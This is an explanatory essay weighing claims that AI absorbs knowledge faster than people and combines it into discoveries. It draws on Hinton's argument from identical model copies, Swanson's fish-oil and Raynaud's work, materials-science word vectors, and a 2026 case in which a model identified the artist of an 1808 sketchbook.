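# Rapid AI knowledge absorption and cross-domain synthesis: the claims and the evidence

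## The claim that machines can absorb human knowledge faster than people

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it by running it on a large body of text, called the training corpus, and adjusting it where it predicts badly. The corpora behind the best-known models contain trillions of words and include research papers, textbooks, computer code and web pages on nearly every subject that people write about.

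Some forecasters conclude from this that AI could connect scientific fields faster than any university could. Researchers specialise, and someone who studies soil bacteria will probably never read a nuclear engineering journal, but a model can be trained on both literatures. The argument makes three claims: that machines absorb more than people, that they therefore combine more, and that they therefore discover more. The second and third claims each need their own evidence, because a model can absorb a great deal but connect little of it, or make many connections that are not useful.

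Suppose a veterinary journal reports that a certain enzyme drives a liver disease in sheep, and a chemistry journal reports that a dye blocks the same enzyme. *Absorption* means that a model takes in either report, whether through training or by reading it at the time of use. If a vet asks what drives the disease and the model gives the journal's answer, that is *retrieval*, because the answer was already in the literature. *Synthesis* means combining the two reports into a statement that neither contains, here that the dye might treat the sheep. This synthesis is *cross-domain* because the two groups of researchers seldom read or cite one another. *Discovery* also requires someone to show that the statement is true, that nobody knew it before and that it matters. If the dye turns out to poison the sheep or never reach the liver, the synthesis does not count as a discovery.

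### How a model takes in text

A language model is a neural network, a program that loosely simulates brain cells. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on such networks, described one in WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025) as pretend neurons joined by pretend connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a *weight*. Learning means changing these weights, and Hinton said the basic problem is how to decide whether a given connection should become stronger or weaker.

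Software first cuts the training text into *tokens*, units that average about three quarters of an English word. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The text supplies the correct token, and the usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The penalty is about 0.15 bits if that probability was 90%, and about 10 bits if it was one in a thousand. A method called backpropagation then calculates, for every weight, whether a slight increase would have raised or lowered the penalty, and the training procedure shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it.

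In a June 2025 podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Hinton illustrated the size of such a step with the example of a connection that used to contribute 2.4 "votes" towards switching on a neuron and now contributes 2.5. To explain why surprise matters, he said that a listener learns little from the last word of "fish and chips" and rather more from the last word of "fish and cucumber".

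This procedure has no step that stores sentences. The abstract of Hinton's June 2025 *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* for the University of Bristol describes a tiny language model from 1985 that learned from its errors in predicting the next word. The model stored no sentences, yet it could complete ones it had never seen. Today's models are vastly larger and do reproduce some passages word for word, but they learn from the same kind of error.

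A trained model can also take in text, such as a paper, that a user pastes into the conversation or a search program fetches, and use it to answer. This doesn't change the model's weights, so they retain nothing from the paper after the conversation ends.

### Hinton's argument from identical copies

Towards the end of his decade at Google, Hinton was trying to get language models to run on analogue hardware, which would use much less energy. He said in the podcast interview that this work made him realize how much better digital machines are at sharing what they learn.

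In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton starts from the fact that a digital computer keeps its program separate from its hardware, so the same weights produce the same behaviour on any suitable computer. Developers can therefore, he argues, run thousands of identical copies of a model on thousands of different datasets and pool the results. By contrast, a complete list of one person's connection strengths would be useless to anyone else, because each person's neurons differ a little and connect a little differently.

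Each copy uses its share of the text to compute a proposed change to every weight, and the copies pool these changes by averaging them. If the N copies propose changes d₁, d₂, …, d_N to some weight, every copy changes that weight by (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N)/N. Afterwards the copies are identical again, and each has weights shaped by text that only the others processed. Averaging works only because the copies start out identical, so that a given weight has the same function in all of them.

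People cannot transfer knowledge directly from one brain to another. On Hinton's rough account, a listener's brain adjusts its connections until it would have been more likely to produce the speaker's words. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports Hinton's 2023 example of a person who has learned a lot of quantum mechanics and needs a long and painful process to get anyone else to understand it. Hinton therefore concludes that chatbots such as GPT-4 and Gemini can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

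In the podcast interview, Hinton estimated that a sentence carries perhaps 100 bits and that people are lucky to pass on 10 bits a second, while copies of a model exchange trillions of bits a second. He called that "billions of times" better, though his figures imply at least a hundred billion. In the abstract of his Bristol lecture, from the same month, the figure is "millions of times". In an undated interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he estimated that copies with a trillion connections share around a trillion bits in a single exchange. His comparisons vary so widely that the numbers are better read as illustrations than as measurements.

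These figures also describe the capacity of the channel rather than the amount of knowledge that passes through it. A copy that has just processed a million words has a trillion weight changes to send. But those changes follow from the words and the weights that all the copies already share, so a developer could instead send the words, about 50 million bits of plain text, and let every other copy compute the same changes. Exchanging weight changes saves the other copies that computation. The main gain comes from working in parallel, since a thousand copies can process in a day what would take one copy nearly three years. That advantage is large, and it is enough to support Hinton's argument.

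The averaging happens while developers are training a model, though Hinton's phrasing can suggest otherwise. Brown quotes him as saying that whenever one model learns anything, all the others know it, and Hinton has compared the copies to 10,000 people who all automatically know what any one of them has learned. OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가*, a Korean opinion piece whose title asks whether AI copies really learn and share at once, objects that this misleads the public. Released chatbots do not adjust their weights as they talk to users. The learning happens mostly while developers prepare each new version, and what looks to a user like learning is stored conversation that the software feeds back to the model. The piece also denies that copies on different machines compute exactly the same thing, since processors round numbers differently. That is correct but matters little, because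 small errors barely affect an average.

Some researchers want to lift the restriction. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), has founded a company with his former student Khurram Javed to build systems that keep learning from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. One obstacle is "catastrophic forgetting", in which new training erases what a system learned before, though Sutton thinks this can be solved. For now, two released copies of a model that have read different papers can share what they found only by exchanging text, as people do. They write faster than people, but they are still limited to the channel that Hinton considers so narrow.

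### What the reading ratio measures

The quantity of text is easier to establish. Someone who reads 250 words a minute, 8 hours a day, every day for 60 years, gets through about 2.6 billion words. Meta reported training its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, which is roughly 11 trillion words, or about 4,300 lifetimes of such reading. Alibaba reported about 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3, a family of models released in 2025, which is equivalent to more than 10,000 lifetimes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish comparable figures for their leading models.

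This ratio measures exposure to words. It is in the thousands, as is Hinton's estimate of how much more models learn, but the two match only if a model learns about as much from a word of text as a person does. Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge, objected on his blog that the argument assumes machines learn as much from each example as brains do. If a person learns 4,300 times as much from each word as a model does, the model's greater exposure gives it no advantage.

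Research on language learning points to a gap of about that size. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, limits entrants to training models on 100 million words, an upper estimate of what a child has encountered by age 13. In their report on the first round, the organisers estimated that large models are usually trained on a thousand to ten thousand times more text than children need, and said the models still did worse than people on many tests.

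That seems to roughly cancel a reading advantage of 4,300 to 10,000 times, but only for learning language, because the contest mostly tests grammar and general command of language. A 13-year-old may have excellent command of English and know no organic chemistry, so the figures don't show how many more words a model needs than a person to learn a body of facts. The word count also omits everything a child sees and handles, so it overstates how efficiently people learn. The gap can also shrink. The winning entries in the first round outperformed models trained on trillions of words, partly by going over the same small corpus many times.

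Huszár's objection therefore weakens Hinton's multiplier more than his claim about breadth. There is no agreed unit for measuring what a model knows, and Hinton has said both "a thousand times" and "thousands of times" what a person knows. But anyone can check breadth by asking a model questions. Hinton's claim about breadth was modest in 2025 and is more modest now. He told his podcast host that the host was probably better than GPT-4 at interviewing chief executives and a few other things, but that GPT-4 knew more in almost every other area.

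Learning little per word matters most at the edge of research, where there is usually little to learn from. A new effect may have only three papers on it. A specialist can learn a good deal from them, but in a training corpus of trillions of words they may barely change the model's weights. Supplying the papers when the model is used avoids this problem, provided that a person or search program can identify the right ones, which is often most of the difficulty in work across fields.

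### From absorbing to combining

Hinton expects models to combine what they absorb because they must store a lot of knowledge in relatively few connections. He puts the brain at about 100 trillion connections and GPT-4 at about a trillion, although OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size. If GPT-4 nevertheless holds far more knowledge than a person, each of its connections must store more. The efficient way to do this is to store what different things have in common only once, and then store how they differ. On this account, the need to save space leads a model to find analogies.

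Hinton gives the example of asking GPT-4, when it could not search the web, why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. As he retold it in the podcast interview, GPT-4 replied that the time scales and the energies are very different. But a compost heap generates heat faster as it gets hotter, and a bomb generates neutrons faster as it produces more of them, so both are chain reactions. Hinton believes that GPT-4 had already encoded this likeness during training. He also expects models to be much more creative than people, because he thinks much of creativity is noticing strange analogies.

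The reply is good, but it is weak evidence for synthesis. GPT-4 had no web access, so it could not have searched for the comparison, but it may have retrieved it from a text in its training corpus. Hinton also supplied both halves of the comparison. A researcher who hopes to connect two fields has to find the pair first, which is much harder than explaining why a given pair belongs together, because a million concepts make about 500 billion pairs and very few are worth a second look.

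The storage argument also has a gap, because a system with limited room can save space either by finding common structure or by discarding what it seldom needs. Rare facts from small fields are likely to be lost this way. Even when the weights do encode a similarity, it may never appear in the output unless a question prompts it.

Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, debated some of this with Hinton in Toronto in 2025. *Is AI Creative?*, published by Cohere investor Radical Ventures, contains edited excerpts. Frosst argued that a model gets its knowledge from its initial training on text, and that later training on human feedback only brings that knowledge out. Hinton took this to mean that models mimic their training data, and replied that they have used the data to see relationships and can now be creative with them. He added that language models score well against people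 in tests of creativity. He did not name any tests, and a high score would not show whether a new combination of ideas is true.

In another example, reported by Brown, Hinton says that a doctor who had seen 100 million patients would notice trends that a doctor who had seen a thousand would miss. This is persuasive for patients because their records are similar enough to form one large sample. But papers from distant fields measure different quantities and often use different words for the same thing, so a million more of them need not make any single pattern clearer. Whether models combine facts they learned separately has to be tested by experiment, and as early as 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was asking why they had produced so little despite being trained on so much text.

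### From combining to discovering

People can easily turn a claim about learning into a claim about knowing everything. In his coverage of a lecture Hinton gave at Oxford in 2024, Nathan Gardels, the editor-in-chief of *Noema* magazine, quoted the sentence about learning thousands of times more than any one person, and a few lines later wrote of "virtual omniscience". Hinton's sentence compares a model only with one person, not with everybody combined, let alone with what nobody has yet found out.

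Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known forecast of this kind, the "compressed 21st century", in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Slashdot's *AI Isn't Creating New Knowledge, Hugging Face Co-Founder Says* (2025) summarises it as a century of expected discoveries in five to ten years. Amodei's own forecast is narrower, covering 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology and medicine. Fast absorption is one of his premises. He imagines a system that surpasses Nobel laureates in most relevant fields, takes in information and acts at ten to a hundred times human speed, and runs in millions of copies. He expects cures to require experiments as well as reading, so his system also designs experiments and directs the people and machines that carry them out.

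Amodei listed several things that would slow the progress he forecast. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and experiments on them take time. Some fields lack data; his example was particle physics, where cleverer theorists would still need better accelerators. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that no amount of intelligence could predict them far ahead. Laws, clinical trials and human habits also cause delays, and the laws of physics set absolute limits. Amodei thought that intelligence would eventually overcome many of these obstacles, but more reading does not directly remove any of them. Even if a system had absorbed every paper on Alzheimer's disease, a clinical trial could still take years, so the size of a corpus does not justify his forecast, even for someone who accepts it.

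Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, criticized the forecast on different grounds. He wrote in March 2025 that he had found the essay amazing on first reading and mostly wishful thinking on the second. Slashdot reports his view that models fill in the blanks between facts people already have, while a breakthrough needs a system that doubts its own training data and asks questions nobody expected. Wolf thus accepts that models absorb knowledge and, to some extent, combine it, but he denies that discovery follows. Most of the results that could test his view came later, including a study of 936 AI agents that each wrote a research paper. *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*, in Times Higher Education, reports that 20% of the agents' papers introduced a new method, concept or problem, against 89% of comparable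 human papers.

Hinton still expects discovery to follow. He told a podcast host that models can draw new conclusions from much more data than any person has ever seen, and he guessed that systems much smarter than people at almost everything would arrive in 10 to 20 years. He acknowledged that he could be wrong, because training on human data might somehow keep a system from ever becoming much smarter than the people who produced that data.

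## Joining two literatures that do not cite each other

In 1986 Don Swanson, a physicist turned information scientist at the University of Chicago, published two papers on what he called *undiscovered public knowledge*, meaning conclusions that follow from published work but that nobody has drawn. He made the general case in *The Library Quarterly* and used the other paper to work through a medical example that doctors could then test.

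### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

People with Raynaud's syndrome have attacks, usually in the cold, in which the small arteries of their fingers or toes narrow sharply and the skin turns white or blue. In 1986 doctors knew neither the cause nor a cure.

In Swanson's scheme, C is a disease, A is a substance that might treat it, and B is something measurable in the body that links them. One group of researchers reports that A changes B, and another reports that B is abnormal in people with C. If nobody has considered A and C together, the idea that A might help with C is a candidate for undiscovered public knowledge.

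Here A was fish oil. Papers on Raynaud's reported that many patients had unusually viscous blood, which flows less easily, and that their platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, clumped together more readily than normal. Papers on fish oil reported that it made blood less viscous and platelets less likely to clump. There was also some evidence that it made blood vessels less prone to the constriction that occurs in an attack. Swanson concluded that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

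It doesn't logically follow that fish oil helps people with Raynaud's. Thick blood could be a by-product of the disease, in which case thinning it would not relieve the symptoms, or the oil's effect could be too small for a patient to notice. Swanson's idea was a hypothesis, though an unusually well-supported one, since published experiments already backed each link.

In a 1987 follow-up paper, he compared 25 articles on how fish oil affects blood and blood vessels with 34 articles on Raynaud's and found that neither set cited the other.

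In 1989 DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah, at Albany Medical College, published a double-blind trial comparing fish-oil capsules with olive-oil capsules in 32 patients with Raynaud's. The researchers put the patients' hands in cold water and timed how long it took to bring on an attack. Among those taking fish oil, the median time rose from about 31 minutes to about 46 after six weeks. The benefit appeared only in patients with primary Raynaud's, the form that occurs without another disease behind it. Cold water had brought on attacks in 11 of these patients before they took fish oil. It no longer did in five of them, compared with one of nine patients on olive oil.

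This supports Swanson's hypothesis but doesn't settle it. With groups that small, chance alone would produce a split at least as favourable to fish oil about 12% of the time. Fish oil has not become a standard treatment, and doctors who prescribe a drug for Raynaud's usually start with one that relaxes the blood vessels.

Swanson seems to have found the fish-oil connection more or less by accident, but he found his next one, published in 1988, by a deliberate search. He noted what recurred in the migraine literature and looked for a substance connected with many of the same things. Magnesium had eleven such connections. For instance, drugs that block calcium from entering cells seemed to prevent some migraines, and magnesium naturally does much the same thing. The two literatures were not completely separate, because the physiologist Burton Altura had proposed in 1985 that magnesium might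 work against migraine. In a German trial with 81 patients, published in 1996, attacks fell by 42% on magnesium and 16% on a placebo, but another German trial from the same year, with 69 patients, found no benefit. American neurologists rated magnesium "probably effective" in their 2012 guideline.

### Programs that search for the missing link

Swanson and the neuroscientist Neil Smalheiser turned the scheme into a program called Arrowsmith, which they described in 1997. The user gives it two sets of article titles, say on migraine and on magnesium, and it lists the words and phrases that occur in both, leaving out words too common to be informative. A specialist then searches the list for plausible Bs. Other researchers wrote programs for the harder task of proposing a treatment when the user supplies only the disease. The field became known as *literature-based discovery*.

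These programs easily produced candidates. If papers on a disease mention 500 substances and processes, and papers on each of those mention 500 more, there are already 250,000 routes from that one disease. Most of them run through something like inflammation, which is connected with nearly everything. Many of the programs also treated two terms as linked whenever they appeared in the same title or abstract, so a paper reporting that a drug had no effect on platelets linked the two as strongly as a paper reporting a large effect. Later programs extracted statements such as "X inhibits Y" and ranked the results. This helped, but a specialist still had to read the papers behind each suggestion, and someone had to run an experiment.

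The programs were also hard to evaluate. Developers often tested whether a program could rediscover Swanson's findings using papers published before 1986. This was a sensible first check, but there were only a handful of findings and the developers already knew them, so they could keep adjusting a program until fish oil ranked near the top of its list.

Meliha Yetisgen-Yildiz and Wanda Pratt proposed a broader test in 2009. The program reads only papers published before a cutoff date, and a connection it suggests counts as correct if the two terms appear together in later papers. This gives thousands of test cases instead of a handful. But the test rewards a program for predicting what researchers will write about, whether or not it turns out to be true, and penalises it for finding a real connection that researchers still overlook, even though finding such connections was the purpose of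 the exercise.

### Word vectors and thermoelectric materials

Swanson's scheme needs a named B. In 2019 Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues, mostly at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, showed in *Nature* that a program could do something similar without one. They trained Word2vec, a small neural network, on about 3.3 million abstracts, mostly from materials science. Word2vec represents each word as a vector, here a list of 200 numbers, and adjusts the numbers until the vector predicts the words near it well. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, even if they never appear together. The usual measure of similarity between vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them, u·v/(|u||v|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

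The researchers used this measure to look for thermoelectric materials, which turn a difference in temperature into electricity. They ranked materials by how similar their vectors were to the vector for "thermoelectric" and excluded those the abstracts had already discussed as thermoelectrics. That left 7,663 candidates with a calculated *power factor*, S²σ, where S is the voltage a material produces per degree of temperature difference and σ is its electrical conductivity. The average power factor of the top ten candidates was 3.6 times the average for all candidates and 2.4 times the average for known thermoelectrics.

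For example, the name of one high-ranking material, CsAgGa₂Se₄, tended to appear near words such as "chalcogenide" (a compound of sulphur, selenium or tellurium) and "band gap", as did the names of many known thermoelectrics. Those words linked the material to thermoelectrics, much as blood viscosity linked two literatures for Swanson, but nobody had to pick them out.

Tshitoyan and colleagues then repeated the exercise using only abstracts published up to a given year, for 18 years starting in 2001. Materials in the top 50 were on average about eight times as likely as a randomly chosen unstudied material to appear in the literature as thermoelectrics within the next five years. They were about three times as likely when compared with materials that have a band gap, which is a fairer comparison. One of the best thermoelectrics now known, CuGaTe₂, would have been among the top five suggestions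 four years before researchers reported it in 2012.

This is better evidence than rediscovering the fish oil link, because there were many predictions and the program had no access to the later papers. But the eightfold figure has the same weakness as Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt's test, since it measures what researchers chose to study. The power factors are calculations and leave out thermal conductivity, which has to be low in a good thermoelectric. The search also stayed largely within materials science, so it was hardly cross-domain.

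Word2vec gives each word a single vector, which can only show that two words are close. A language model represents a word differently depending on the sentence. It can also write out a hypothesis, propose a test and, with a search tool, look for evidence.

### An unsigned sketchbook from 1808

Mark Humphries, a historian at Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada, reported a case of this kind in November 2026, involving a leather-bound sketchbook at Yale's Beinecke Library. An unknown traveller had used it to record a journey from Montreal to Fort William, on Lake Superior, and back. Drawings or watercolours appear on 34 of its 84 pages, and some show places that were gone within a few years. Humphries had come across the book in 2022 and had spent many hours trying to find out who drew it.

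Fur traders used the route constantly, so the artist could have been any of several thousand people. Twitchy's *She MAD! Howard Prof Trashes Fellow Historian's Discovery, Flips OUT When Questioned* (2026) reproduces posts in which Humphries counted only four dated and labelled pictures, while most news reports say three. Many of the records that might have helped are handwritten, untranscribed and scattered over dozens of archives, according to Antena 3's *Noul model OpenAi, GPT-6.2 Astra, a rezolvat un mister istoric*, a Romanian report that also gives Humphries's prompt.

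Humphries had early access to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November, and wanted to try it on something he thought impossible. He gave it images of the sketchbook, said where the book was, and asked who could have made the pictures. He also mentioned Kendall and Berczy, two men he had wondered about but not investigated. After 22 minutes and one second, the model named someone he had never heard of, Louis-Guy-Charles-Guillaume de Rohan-Chabot, vicomte de Chabot, a French aristocrat who had become a British army officer.

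CzechCrunch's *Jako nejlepší detektiv na světě* gives the fullest account of how the model arrived at that name. The model ruled out Kendall and Berczy because they were elsewhere on the dates written on the drawings. In the diary of Joseph Frobisher, a Montreal fur merchant, it found that Chabot had left Lachine, just outside Montreal, on 6 June 1808, heading west. That fitted a drawing of the Ottawa River dated five days later. A collection of letters published about a century ago then placed Chabot at Fort St. Joseph, which is also in the sketchbook. Finally, the model found a mention of a travel diary by Chabot in a footnote to Juliette Reboul's 2014 doctoral dissertation on aristocratic families who fled the French Revolution. It suggested that Humphries order a microfilm copy of the diary from Cleveland State University.

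This account is partly a reconstruction. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-6.2 makes 'significant historical discovery' in only 22 minutes*, Humphries acknowledges that he cannot fully see how the model works. Reports also differ on what the footnote contributed. 24 Канал's *Найновіша модель OpenAI за 20 хвилин знайшла автора таємничого альбому 1808 року*, a Ukrainian summary of his TechCrunch interview, treats the footnote as the breakthrough. In CzechCrunch's version, the model already had Chabot's name when it found the footnote, which supplied a way to check it.

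The results from a second model fit CzechCrunch's version better. Humphries later gave the same problem to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which named Chabot after about 35 minutes but did not find the diary. The merchant's diary and the letters were apparently enough to identify a suspect. The second run also makes it less likely that Astra's answer was a lucky guess. Fable probably didn't get the name from Humphries's announcement either, since the announcement also mentioned the diary.

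### What Humphries checked by hand

At first Humphries thought the answer too unlikely to be right. He ordered scans of the diary from Cleveland, along with its first part from a private family archive in France. He found that the handwriting matched the captions in the sketchbook and the diarist had been in the right places on the right dates. In the entry for 18 June 1808, after arriving at Fort St. Joseph, the diarist wrote "I took a sketch" and described the view shown in one of the drawings.

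That is strong evidence that the diarist drew the pictures, but weaker evidence that the diarist was Chabot, because the diary is unsigned. CzechCrunch reports that Astra kept calling it an anonymous diary attributed to Chabot. Humphries considered this excessive and blamed the model's training in mathematics, where any gap in a proof is a failure. The wording was reasonable, though, because the handwriting connects the sketchbook to the diary but not to a name. The name rests on the archives' attribution and on Chabot having made the same journey that June. Those are good reasons, and a signed letter in the same handwriting would strengthen them.

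Yale has not endorsed the conclusion. The Russian article *GPT-6.2 Astra раскрыла автора рисунков 1808 года* (2026) points out that the library's catalogue still lists the artist as unknown and that nobody has published an independent scholarly review. Humphries says the other leading experts he consulted were as surprised as he was.

Ana Lucia Araujo, a historian at Howard University, objected on X that this was a "discovery" only for someone who did not know the period or the French sources. Humphries replied that Chabot's family is well known in French history, but that to his knowledge nobody had cited the diary in work on the Canadian fur trade or connected Chabot with the sketchbook. He offered to correct the record if he was wrong. Araujo's objection is less damaging than it sounds, because undiscovered public knowledge always consists of things that somebody already knows. An earlier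 publication that makes the connection would refute Humphries, but the reports of the exchange don't mention one. Still, Swanson counted citations to show that his two literatures were separate, while Humphries is relying on his own knowledge of the field and that of the colleagues he asked.

The diary may matter more than the attribution. It is about 162 pages long and came with extracts that Chabot had copied from the papers of the North West Company, a fur-trading firm. Humphries thinks some of the original papers no longer exist. He told TechCrunch that the find was significant but unlikely to make anyone's career.

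It was also the best result from a larger set of attempts. Humphries had also asked the model other questions about fur-trade sources, and 24 Канал reports that in some cases it only guessed cautiously at who had written or drawn something. None of the reports gives the number of questions he tried, so the case shows that the model can do this but not how often.

### Two searches, forty years apart

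Nobody treating Raynaud's was asking about fish oil, so much of Swanson's contribution was to see that the question was worth asking. Humphries had already been asking his question for four years, and it had a single right answer, so Astra had less to do than Swanson in that respect. But it had more to do than GPT-4 did when Hinton asked it how a compost heap is like an atom bomb, because Humphries supplied only the sketchbook and two wrong names, and Astra had to find the other literature itself.

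It also did so quickly. Swanson relied on database searches and a great deal of reading, and he did not publish a time to compare with Astra's 22 minutes. Humphries's own estimate is more useful. The Hong Kong report *教授稱 GPT-6.2 Astra 22 分鐘追查匿名素描本 作者或是法國子爵* (unwire.hk, 2026) says he told Business Insider that a person could have done the same research, but that the documents mention hundreds of people and checking each of them would take years. Chabot's name would not have stood out in Frobisher's diary, and historians of the fur trade had no particular reason to open a dissertation on French refugees. The model could follow leads that a historian would sensibly have skipped. The 22 minutes do not include the wait for the microfilm, the comparison of handwriting or the three working days that Humphries says he needed to write it all up. But he began testing the model in late October and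 announced the result on 24 November, so the whole process took about a month at most.

Swanson's hypothesis was tested three years later in a trial with 32 patients, which left room for doubt. The difference from the sketchbook case has little to do with AI. In 1986 nobody knew whether fish oil helps people with Raynaud's, so no amount of reading could have settled the question. Someone had known since 1808 who drew the sketchbook, and the diary that identified the artist was already on microfilm in Cleveland.

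## Why models that had read so much had found so little

In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, a podcast episode released on 8 August 2023, host Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why models that had memorized nearly all human knowledge had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel said that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorized that much would notice that two different things cause the same symptom and would see a cure. Swanson had reached his fish-oil hypothesis in much the same way, from far less material.

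Amodei agreed that there had been no big discoveries. He said the models showed "ordinary creativity", such as writing a sonnet in the style of Cormac McCarthy, and drew the connections an ordinary person would draw. He blamed the lack of discoveries mainly on skill, which he expected to improve with scaling, meaning larger models trained on more data. But he added that the models already knew far more than people, so perhaps they should have had some advantage even at a modest level of skill. "I don't really have an answer to that," he said. He guessed that a discovery takes both the connections and a fairly high level of skill, and that models were close to having both in biology, where knowing many facts matters more than in physics.

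The premise of Patel's question no longer holds. A model has since identified the artist of the 1808 sketchbook from sources that, as far as Humphries knows, nobody had put together, and models have solved open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. But Patel repeated his question in February 2025, and that April a chapter of Dwarkesh Podcast's *AI 2027* (2025), with the blogger Scott Alexander and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, was still titled "Why LLMs aren't making discoveries". The proposed explanations are still worth testing, because developers have since given models some of the things they supposedly lacked, but not others.

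### Whether anyone had asked

In 2023 the economist Alex Tabarrok joked that the models probably had made such connections, but people hadn't asked for them. He recalled the joke in *Dwarkesh's Question*, a February 2025 post on the blog *Marginal Revolution*, but by then thought it "less clear" that this was the reason.

This explanation has some merit. A chatbot produces nothing until someone prompts it, and most people want help with something they are already doing. Humphries got his answer by asking. Noah Carl, writing in *Aporia* magazine, describes answering Patel with a study in which AI produced 35 of the 40 best ideas for new products and Wharton business students produced five. He later admitted this was a poor answer, because Patel had meant scientific discoveries.

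But anyone who read Patel's question could easily have asked a chatbot for a cure that doctors had overlooked. Checking the answer was harder, because the chatbot would have produced a list and the person asking would have had no quick way to tell whether anything on it was right. Researchers may also have used a model's ideas without crediting it, just as they don't credit a search engine. That could hide many small contributions, but chatbots had tens of millions of users, so someone would probably have talked about a large one.

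The economist Tyler Cowen, who writes the blog with Tabarrok, has suggested a different explanation. Economist Writing Every Day's *Is the Universe Legible to Intelligence* (2024) quotes him telling Patel that some problems may have no answer and that the universe may not be "that legible", in which case even a GPT-11 would be of little use. Patel replied that billions of copies sharing knowledge might achieve more than any single system. Cowen may be right about some problems, but this doesn't explain why models missed connections between facts already in print, since connections of that kind, such as the one between fish oil and Raynaud's, can be found.

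### Skill, training and tools

Amodei's prediction has held up better. In a second interview with Patel, about three years after the first, he said that the technology had advanced roughly as he expected, give or take a year or two. But besides making models bigger, developers trained them by reinforcement learning to work through long problems and connected them to search engines and other software, so scale alone can't explain what followed.

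His remarks about biology now look less accurate. In the 2023 interview he said that models were only beginning to prove relatively simple theorems and sometimes made "really dumb mistakes". Since then, some of the clearest discoveries by language models have been in mathematics, probably because an expert or a program can check a proof without running an experiment, whereas a proposed cure needs a trial.

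Patel also posted his question on Twitter. According to Carl, the most popular reply came from Eric Michaud, a graduate student at MIT, who speculated that higher cognition may not be the best way for a model to get better at predicting the next token. Suppose, for example, that understanding a paper's central insight cuts the prediction penalty on ten of its 10,000 tokens from 10 bits to 1, saving 90 bits in total. If the model instead learns a punctuation pattern that saves a hundredth of a bit on every token, it saves 100 bits, so training would reward the punctuation pattern slightly more.

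Amodei made a similar point in the interview, saying that if scaling ever stopped working, his explanation would be that a few rare tokens matter most and the rest had drowned them out. Michaud's account also fits what happened next. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for a correct answer or a working program, which changes the objective he thought was at fault, and progress has been fastest where a computer can supply that reward. But Amodei would also expect this if more training of any kind improves skill, so the record fits both explanations.

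The software engineer Sean Goedecke blames a lack of "scaffolding", the ordinary software around a model that feeds it useful data and acts on its output. The sketchbook case supports him, because a model that could not search would have had to remember every source that Astra found.

### A model that daydreams

In *LLM Daydreaming*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen takes up Patel's question and points to two differences between chatbots and human researchers. First, people keep learning, while a released model's weights stay fixed. Gwern compares such a model to a person with amnesia who cannot form new memories, and he knows of no such person who produced a major new idea. Second, people keep thinking when they are not working on anything in particular, and may have ideas unrelated to what they were just doing. Gwern connects this with the default mode network, a set of brain regions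 that becomes active when the mind wanders.

He proposes a program that would do something similar:

1. The program picks two pieces of text at random from a large store.
2. A model looks for a connection that isn't obvious, for instance by asking whether the two describe the same problem in different fields.
3. A second prompt makes the model act as a critic and score the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
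4. The program adds the best results to the store, where it can pair them with other things.

Gwern expects this to work because recognizing a good idea is easier than having one, just as laughing at a pun is easier than making one. He also thinks it is enough to combine facts two at a time. If a discovery depends on three facts, the program can join two of them, store the result and combine it with the third later, as long as the first connection is interesting enough to keep.

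This explanation for the lack of discoveries has not held up well. Released models still have fixed weights, yet Astra found Chabot in answer to a direct question. An agent can also make up for some of what it can't learn by writing notes and rereading them later. In a discussion of *LLM Daydreaming*, one commenter objected that the incapacity was practical rather than fundamental, citing an anecdote about a model that solved a step in making a chemical when nobody could find a published solution. That is only one anecdote, but it would already have been a small exception to Patel's premise.

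The proposal is more useful for finding connections that nobody thinks to ask about. In *AI note garden*, Boris Smus describes an early attempt with GPT-3. A short script picked two of his notes at random and had the model look for a connection between them. He found the results "often nonsensical and surreal".

### Testing a process that recombines ideas

Zahn, Evans and Eagleman built a more elaborate process of this kind and published the results in *Discovery by Dreaming* (July 2026), which doesn't cite Gwern. Their program, Sapience, stores scientific findings as short claims, each with a field and a level of confidence. It puts claims from different fields into one prompt and asks Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look for shared mechanisms or similar behaviour. It then stores any connection as a new claim. If the two original claims have confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, the new one starts at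 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

The paper's main claim is that recombining knowledge across fields is valuable and going over a single field again is not. The evidence for this is mixed. A language model judging the connections accepted 100% of them, both across fields and within one field. It also accepted 93% when the researchers gave the claims to the model directly, without the replay process. The judge accepted so much that its verdicts couldn't show any advantage for crossing fields, and Zahn and colleagues withdrew an earlier headline result that had seemed to show one.

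They also reran the process with fields paired at random. The judge accepted all five of the original pairs and at most one of the five random ones, a difference that would arise by chance about 5% of the time. In another test, the judge called 47% of connections genuine when the fields had a real link and 44% when they were supposedly unrelated. The researchers concluded that these unrelated fields had too much in common, so they tried more distant pairs, such as medieval history and galaxy dynamics. The judge still called 8.9% of those connections genuine. An AI judge can therefore recognize some nonsense, but it accepts far too many connections between fields that merely sound alike.

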